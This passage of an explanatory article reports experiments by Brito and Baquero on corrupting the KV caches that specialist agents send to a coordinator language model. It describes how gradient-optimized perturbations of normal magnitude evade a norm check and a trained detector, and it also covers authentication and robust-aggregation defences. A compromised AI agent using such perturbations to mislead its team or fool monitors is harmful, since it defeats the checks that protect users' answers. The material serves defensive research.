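The attacker could easily avoid the check by keeping the magnitude normal. Such a change did no harm in a random direction. But when the attacker used the coordinator's gradients to find the most harmful direction, only five answers were correct, and the check rejected none of the 65 corrupted caches. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the same attack reduced correct answers from 47 to 16, again with no rejections.

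The contrast between random and optimized directions matches the earlier calculation for the median, where an error of a given length did much more harm if the adversary knew which directions the receiver relied on. Brito and Baquero found that the attack needs new information of this kind for every question. Changes optimized for one question did much less damage on another, and a single change designed for all questions did none. This requirement is a greater obstacle for attackers outside the team, because a compromised teammate with a copy of the receiver's network could compute the gradients itself.

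Brito and Baquero also trained a detector to recognize corrupted caches and remove the most suspicious one. When the attacker also optimized against the detector, it rejected none of the 65 corrupted caches, and the coordinator got six answers right. Removing caches at random at the same rate gave seven correct answers, so the detector did not help against this attacker.

### What authentication can and cannot do

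A message authentication code protected the caches much more reliably, but against a different threat. The sender computes a short tag from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks that the tag matches. Anyone who alters the message without knowing the key can't produce a valid tag. In Brito and Baquero's tests, the check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. These tests used stored records of the caches, but separate tests on real cache data confirmed that changing a single number causes the check to fail.

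The receiver can then discard the altered message and use the others. With one specialist's cache missing, the coordinator got 22 of the 65 answers right, about the same as without an attack. The method doesn't depend on the length of the message or on how honest messages vary, so robust averaging is unnecessary if the only threat is tampering in transit.

However, authentication does not protect against the adversary in the running example, because a compromised sender has its own key and can attach a valid tag to any vector. Brito and Baquero state this limit, which also applies if an attacker steals the key.

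### When the honest message is the outlier

Brito and Baquero didn't test a median, a trimmed mean or a spectral filter on the caches. They doubt that such rules carry over from distributed learning, where honest workers all estimate the same gradient. Their specialists have different evidence, so an honest one may be an outlier because it received information that the others didn't.

One of their experiments, which repeated each question with every possible subset of the specialists, supports this concern. Of the 21 questions that the coordinator answered correctly with all the caches, 10 had at least one specialist whose removal made the answer wrong. A rule that discards the most unusual cache could therefore turn a correct answer into a wrong one if the coordinator needs that cache.

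On the other hand, the coordinator did just as well on average when it ignored one specialist chosen in advance. On HotPotQA the loss was also small, with 45 correct answers out of 100 instead of 47. These results are compatible, since a question may have only one essential specialist among four, and removing a cache can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. The harm from discarding an honest message therefore depends on whether the rule tends to discard important ones. A rule that discards outliers might well do so when only one agent has the crucial evidence.

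The coordinator also keeps all the caches instead of averaging them, and attends to whatever seems relevant, so a specialist's unique evidence isn't diluted. Averaging the messages would lose some of that evidence even without an attack. The collapse under random replacement is therefore a warning about learned messages in general, but it doesn't predict how far a bad message would move a median.

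### Effective rank and spectral rules

The effective rank of real messages would show how much a coordinate-wise rule loses relative to the largest directional variance, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Brito and Baquero measured it for the vectors they tested. There is only indirect evidence that the effective rank is well below the number of coordinates. The embeddings that Anderson and Phillips tested varied much more in some directions than in others, and CommNet's messages fell into clusters.

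A team can measure the effective rank from clean runs, using the variances of each step's messages around their own average. For the four honest messages in the first worked example, the two variances are 3.75 and 2.55, so the effective rank is about 1.5. In a small team, the number of messages already limits the penalty. It can't exceed about 2.4 with seven honest messages, or √2 (about 1.4) with three honest caches, even for vectors of 35 million numbers. Measuring the effective rank would be more informative for a large team, where the penalty can vary much more.

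It would also help to compare coordinate-wise and spectral rules directly on small groups of learned vectors. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann briefly mention a related test. They tried the high-dimensional filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues in their graph networks and found that it removed few of the links the attacker had added, perhaps because each node had too few vectors. They give no figures, so we can't tell how the filter compared with the median. Their explanation is consistent with the earlier calculation for eight messages, in which a filter couldn't detect a single corrupted message of ordinary length.
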